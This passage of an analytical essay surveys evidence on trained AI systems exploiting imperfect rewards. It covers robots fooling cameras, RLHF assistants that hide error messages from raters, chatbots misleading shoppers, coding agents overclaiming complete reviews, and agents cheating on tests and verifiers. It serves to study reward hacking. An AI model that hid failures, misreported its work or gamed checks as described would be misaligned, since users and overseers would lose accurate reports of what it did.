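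The diamond maximiser's designer tried to define diamond by hand. A network trained on enough data may already have a usable concept of diamond, which the designer would only have to find. A commenter on *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* was optimistic about this because OpenAI had found a unit in one network that tracked the sentiment of a text. Designers would still have to refine such concepts and reattach the goal to them when the model changed, but the commenter saw no reason to think either task impossible.

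*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which a concept is sure to translate from one model to another. Suppose two screens show the number of blocks in the corner, each against its own random background. Anyone can read the number from either screen, and once they know it, neither screen gives them any further information about the other. This makes the number a natural latent. If "diamond" were a natural latent, a designer would have good reason to expect a counterpart in the agent's model. But some sets of observations have no natural latent, even approximately.

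A learned concept will also have errors, and an agent that searches hard for high scores will tend to find them. Suppose a diamond detector is wrong about one plan in 10,000 and gives each of those plans the highest possible score. An agent that considers 100 random plans has about a 1% chance of finding one. With the same detector, the chance rises to 63% for 10,000 plans and over 99.99% for 100,000.

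The harm this does depends on the error. The commenter imagined a detector that recognised only stones with the classic diamond shape. An agent using it would never build a planet of pure carbon, but it would still make a lot of diamond. Image classifiers give reason to expect worse, since changes too small for people to notice can make them misidentify a picture. An agent that exploited similar errors might fill the world with strange objects that its detector counted as diamonds.

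The commenter's remedy was for the agent to track its uncertainty and prefer cases that clearly belong to the category. This works if the detector assigns low confidence wherever it is wrong, but the agent will also prefer plans that lead to cases the detector puts in the category wrongly but with high confidence.

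## What trained systems do when reward comes from sensors, tests or raters

An agent that searches hard for high scores tends to find the mistakes in whatever produces the scores. Designers have rewarded many trained systems through a camera, a suite of tests or a human rater, so there is evidence about how often this happens and why. Each of these instruments turns some part of the world into a number, and each gives the same number to some situations that the designer would want to tell apart.

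A system can get a high score for bad work without aiming for the score. The sensor, test or rater may pass bad work that the system would have produced anyway. Training may also reinforce behavior that was wrongly rewarded, without the system representing the sensor, test or rater at all. Only some studies can distinguish these cases from one in which the system works out what will be accepted and aims for that.

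### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on people's judgements instead of a written reward function. A person watches two short video clips and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. A program looks for the reward function that best explains the person's choices, and the robot learns to maximise it. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

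Another robot, meant to grasp objects, learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object without touching it. This looked like a grasp because the raters had no good way to judge depth from the picture. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate.

The case supports Turner's argument against rewards on images, since a real grasp and a false one looked alike to the raters. But it is weak evidence about the robot's goal, because the raters rewarded anything that looked like a grasp, and hovering in front of the object may have been easier to learn than holding it. OpenAI's fix also changed only how the raters observed the grasp.

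### Raters who see part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what this kind of training leads to in general. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies also use to train chatbots. In their model, the assistant sees the full state of the world, while the rater sees only observations, such as a log file. From the observations $\vec o$, the rater forms a belief $B(\vec s\mid\vec o)$ about which sequence of states $\vec s$ produced them, and tends to prefer observations with a higher expected return under that belief.

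Let $G(\vec s)$ be the true return of a sequence, and suppose that a given sequence always produces the same observations, $O(\vec s)$. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then learns the following function, up to a constant:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=\sum_{\vec s'}B\big(\vec s'\mid O(\vec s)\big)\,G(\vec s').$$

This is a belief reward, but the belief is the rater's and not the agent's.

Lang and colleagues define two ways the result can go wrong. A policy's overestimation error, $\bar E^+$, is the average amount by which its behaviour looks better to the rater than it is, and its underestimation error, $\bar E^-$, is the average amount by which its behaviour looks worse. A policy shows "deceptive inflation" if it has a larger overestimation error than the truly best policy and looks better to the rater. It shows "overjustification" if it has a smaller underestimation error than the truly best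 policy but is actually worse. For example, a doctoral student overjustifies by spending a whole weekly meeting on the details of last week's work, which keeps the adviser well informed but leaves no time to plan.

Writing $J$ for a policy's true value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its value in the rater's eyes, the definitions give

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi).$$

Suppose training selects a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse. The gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is must then be larger for the selected policy, so it has more overestimation, less underestimation or both. It therefore shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, which is Lang and colleagues' main theorem.

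In their example, an assistant has installed a graphics driver, for a reward of 1, and can go on to install a second package. The second installation works half the time. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and a failure hidden this way subtracts another 1. Successes always appear in the log. If the log shows only the driver, the assistant either stopped there or hid a failure, and the rater considers these equally likely.

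| Plan | True value | Value in the rater's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Install the package and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install the package and hide any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

A hidden failure is really worth −5, but the rater sees a silent log and values it at −2, halfway between 1 and −5. The plan to hide errors therefore looks worth $\tfrac12(11)+\tfrac12(-2)=4.5$, and training selects it. This problem, called deceptive inflation, persists until the rater is more than five-sixths sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. In simulated training, the assistant switched to honest logging where the theory predicted.

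A more suspicious rater can cause the other problem. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping after the driver is the best plan, worth 1, but to the rater it looks worth −4.4. Trying the installation and logging the result both is and looks worth −2.5. Training then selects an installation that will probably fail, because the rater prefers a visible failure to a silent log.

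Kaelbling and colleagues argued that a belief can be rewarded because it comes from a correct model, but the rater here lacks a correct model of the assistant. A rater who knew that the assistant always hid its errors would value a silent log at −5 and the plan at its true 3.0. Lang and colleagues show that the discrepancy disappears whenever the rater knows the assistant's policy and makes no reasoning errors, though they consider that condition unrealistic.

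They also tried telling the learning algorithm what the simulated rater believed. In three of four test cases, this produced the best policy where ordinary RLHF had not, though they attributed one of the three to luck. In the remaining case, the one in the table, the assistant still hid its errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the algorithm can't learn from the ratings how much the rater would value each kind of success separately.

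A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), suggests a simpler change for some cases. In ordinary RLHF, the network that predicts ratings may train on the full record when the rater saw only part of it, and so learn to give hidden errors good ratings. If the network trains only on what the rater saw, it could in theory learn how bad visible errors are and then apply this to full records.

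### Ratings before and after the outcome

A rater may also have to judge advice before anyone has acted on it, and an assistant can then get a better rating by making the rater too hopeful. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with shopping chatbots. Each chatbot had information on the features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. One chatbot learned from ratings given straight after the conversation. The other learned from ratings given after a language model had simulated what happened next, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement. A language model also played the rater throughout training.

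Two hundred people then used the finished chatbots, 100 with each. True utility is −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For buying a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
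| Rating once buyers knew the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Decisions that users regretted | 64% | 23% |

A designer who had only the immediate ratings would have seen no real difference between the chatbots. The result supports Silver and Sutton's preference for rewarding consequences over forecasts. It less clearly supports defining reward over the world state, because the outcomes used in training were text from a language model, not facts about a real purchase. Those outcomes helped because nothing the chatbot told the customer could change them.

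*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar divergence. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, an increase of 48%. In shopping conversations, all four kinds of misleading language the paper measured became much more common. The increases on political questions were smaller, ranging from about 4% for unverified claims to about 10% for weasel words.

Misleading answers can become more common without making raters less accurate, so *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured people's accuracy directly. It compared how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after training, using questions the model got wrong both times. It concluded that training had made the model better at convincing people without making it correspondingly better at the tasks. A designer therefore can't correct for rater error using an error rate measured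 only before training.

People who use coding agents are often in the position of the rater with the log, because they read the agent's final report and not the record of what it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files small enough for each model to read in full. Agents left files unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even though a file counted as read if the agent had seen just one line unique to it. In 80.4% of the runs with unread files, the report misled the reader, either by claiming a complete review or by not mentioning the gap. This share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

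Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. When the experimenters required six of the models to delegate parts of the work to subagents, the models covered more files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

These reports overstate the work, as we would expect from deceptive inflation. But Smyth and colleagues only compared each report with the agent's own record. They didn't measure ratings or train anything, and they deliberately defined overclaiming so that it requires no judgement about intent. Their study shows that an agent's report is a poor measure of its work, but not that the agents wanted approval.

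### Tests that pass wrong programs

A test suite checks only some of what a program should do. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether training makes a model exploit the gaps. Zhang trained small language models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to write short programs. Some runs rewarded a program for passing the tests that come with a standard set of tasks, about three per task. The other runs were otherwise identical but used a different suite with about 105 tests per task.

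In the main model, the weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. Zhang examined all 2,821 of that model's programs that passed the weaker tests but failed the larger suite, and confirmed real errors in about 48% of them. Yet the share of false passes settled almost at the start of training and didn't grow over 400 steps, or when training continued to 800. The untrained models already made the same mistakes. On new tasks, the model trained on the larger suite scored only 0.2 points higher than the one trained on the weaker tests.

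This is good evidence that a learner can train on a poor test suite without learning to exploit its errors, at least in small models and short training runs. One likely reason is that each gap in the tests let through particular wrong programs for a particular task, so a model had no general trick to learn. The larger suite measured performance more accurately but hardly improved the model.

Tests overstate the quality of long programs much more than that of short ones. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 tasks, the largest of which was to write the core of an operating system. The agents could run tests of individual features while they worked. Hidden tests then checked those features in combination, as ordinary use would, without adding requirements. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code scored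 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how it searched for solutions. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution was shorter than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks whose reference solution was longer than 25,000. Extra search didn't reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

Zhao and colleagues call the entire gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. An agent that honestly tries to build a database but can't get the parts to work together would show the same gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect if lack of skill caused much of the gap. Some agents did deliberately exploit the visible tests, but we can't identify them from the difference between the two pass rates, which only measures how much the visible tests overstate the result.

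### Agents that work towards the check

The tests in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) contradict the task instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. This rules out lack of skill as an explanation for the cheating. Frontier models cheated often, and stronger models generally cheated more. *SpecBench* found the opposite trend, but the two results are compatible because ability helps an agent both to do a feasible task properly and to get past the tests when the task is infeasible.

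The design resembles Turner's criterion, which is whether an agent would rather get reward without doing the task than do the task without reward. But a benchmark only evaluates a model that has finished training, so passing a test brings the model no reward. A pass alone doesn't show whether the agent has learned to pursue passing tests or has inferred that the user cares more about the tests than about the written instructions.

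Training experiments give more direct evidence about the cause. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that explained the difference, such as "trains with a red car go east". The usual check tests only whether an answer gives the right direction for the trains in the example, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains without stating any rule. Helff and colleagues therefore added a second check that renames all the trains and cars and applies the same answer again, which a list of names fails but a rule about red cars still passes.

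GPT-5 and Olmo3, which were trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, sometimes submitted lists. Models without that training, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, never did. The lists appeared mostly where the rule was hard to find, with 458 of the 498 coming from the harder half of the 20 difficulty levels. They also became more common with more reasoning. When the experimenters raised GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium to high, the number of lists rose from 0 to 32 to 84.

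Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of one model, changing only the check used in training. For the copy trained with the usual check, a gap between its scores on the two checks opened midway through training and kept growing. For the copy trained with the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero. The copies diverged because the model tried answers on which the checks disagreed, whereas the two blue-block robots trained without paint became identical because their rewards never disagreed.

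This supports the view that a designer's choice of reward function matters because of the episodes in which the candidate functions assign different rewards. It also contrasts with Zhang's result, perhaps because listing names is a single trick that works on every problem. The renaming check is still a function of the model's output, but it improves on the usual check by changing the names, which the designer doesn't care about, while keeping the pattern fixed.

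*Countdown-Code* (2026), which tracks the true reward separately from the reward the model receives, found that models trained into cheating also cheated on other programming problems. They did so less often on the hardest set, where cheating is also harder. This transfer fits Højmark and colleagues' argument that finding out what the grader accepts is a single strategy that works across many tasks.

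*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with software tools, which an agent could complete either honestly or through an exploit. The exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that developed its skills mainly through reinforcement learning. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but learned afterwards mainly from examples. This suggests that reinforcement learning caused the higher rate, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

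When Thaman made the shortcuts harder to reach, the exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a drop from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed as many tasks as before, so they had not needed the shortcuts. In 72% of the episodes with an exploit, the model's written reasoning included an explicit justification for it, often that it was a legitimate way to solve the problem. This is at least as consistent with an agent mistaking the check for the task as with one knowingly preferring the check. Some models with exploit rates near zero did exploit harder versions of the tasks, so a low rate on easy tasks is only weak evidence that a model won't exploit harder ones.

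Closing off shortcuts appears to work better than asking agents not to use them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as overlaps between training and test data. The share of runs in which agents took them ranged from 20.8% (Kimi K2.5) to 76.1% (Claude Opus 4.6), and five of the seven agents tested did so more than half the time. In half of the runs, the prompt told the agent not to rely on strategies that would generalise badly, but this did not reliably lower the rate. An agent can benefit from an overlap without noticing it, so some of these cases may be carelessness. The rate also varied from 16.3% to 82.5% between kinds of task, so a single figure for a model is hard to interpret.

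A model can also learn a shortcut after training, while it is being used. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a way to find the hidden answer. Two of the five models never used this shortcut. The other three often played several games before discovering it, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. Turner argued that an agent has to come across a rewarding action before training can strengthen it. Here the model's memory of the shortcut reinforced its use in a similar way, without changing the model's parameters.

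In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that 7% of agents working alone broke a rule against cheating on a faulty test, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the team's shared record. The model was the same in both cases, so whether it cheats on a test depends on whether it has read that cheating was accepted, as well as on its training.

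### Robots rewarded from images

In a simulator, a robot's designer can compute a reward from the true state and compare it with rewards computed from images. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) shows why a designer might still use images. Its robots can practise in video generated by a learned world model. The simulator's test for success uses the positions of objects, which generated video doesn't supply, so the reward has to be computed from the images.

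*WorldArena 2.0* tries three ways of computing the reward. One uses a small network trained on 3,000 simulated runs. Another asks a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, to judge the video without further training. The third measures how closely a predicted picture resembles a picture of the goal. Whatever reward a robot learned from, *WorldArena 2.0* evaluates the robot by the simulator's own criterion, which defines success by the positions of the objects, so the images are used only to estimate success. A robot trained in the simulator has also practised with different physics, so if it does better, the reward may not be the reason.

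*Large Reward Models* (2026) compares four image-based measures of progress as rewards on ManiSkill3, a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot handles objects. Robots trained on these rewards with the same method succeeded in 51.1%, 53.4%, 57.4% and 58.9% of attempts. Each figure comes from a single trained robot, so the difference between the best two could easily be luck.

The same work also compares how often the reward model agreed with the simulator about the trained robot's behaviour and about its earlier behaviour. If training had pushed the robot towards behaviour that the reward model misjudged, agreement should have fallen. Instead, the model's accuracy in judging whether the robot was making progress hardly changed, at 85.2% and 85.5%, and other measures of agreement rose slightly. The trained robot spent more time in successful states, which may be easier to judge, but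 the result is still evidence that a sensor-based reward can keep tracking the world while a robot optimises that reward.

An image-based reward can even teach a robot better than a reward for true success. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained simulated robots on rewards learned from a vision-language model's ratings. On two tasks, picking up objects and putting them down, they did better than robots rewarded only for success. The ratings gave credit for important steps before the robot finished, when the success reward gave no guidance. A reward that measured progress from the true state might have done better still, so the result shows the value of guidance during a task, but not whether rewards should depend on images or states.

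Outside a simulator, no program has access to the true positions of objects, and the best available substitute is usually a person who watches and judges whether the robot succeeded. *RoboReward* (2026) trained a real robot arm to move a toy monkey onto a towel and to open a drawer. The reward at the end of each attempt came from a person, from a vision-language model trained to judge robots, or from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a more general robotics model. Training with the specialised model's rewards closed much of the gap between the base robot and the one trained on human labels, and worked substantially better than training with Gemini's. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, so if the true rate were 50%, chance alone would typically move the result by about 11 percentage points.

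The easiest way for a robot arm to make a closed drawer look open is probably to open it, so success on this task doesn't show whether the robot has learned to pursue an open drawer or an image of one. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the image and the drawer separately, as in the disturbance test. For the 2017 hand, looking successful was easier than succeeding, so a reward model that works well on the drawer could still fail on the hand's task.
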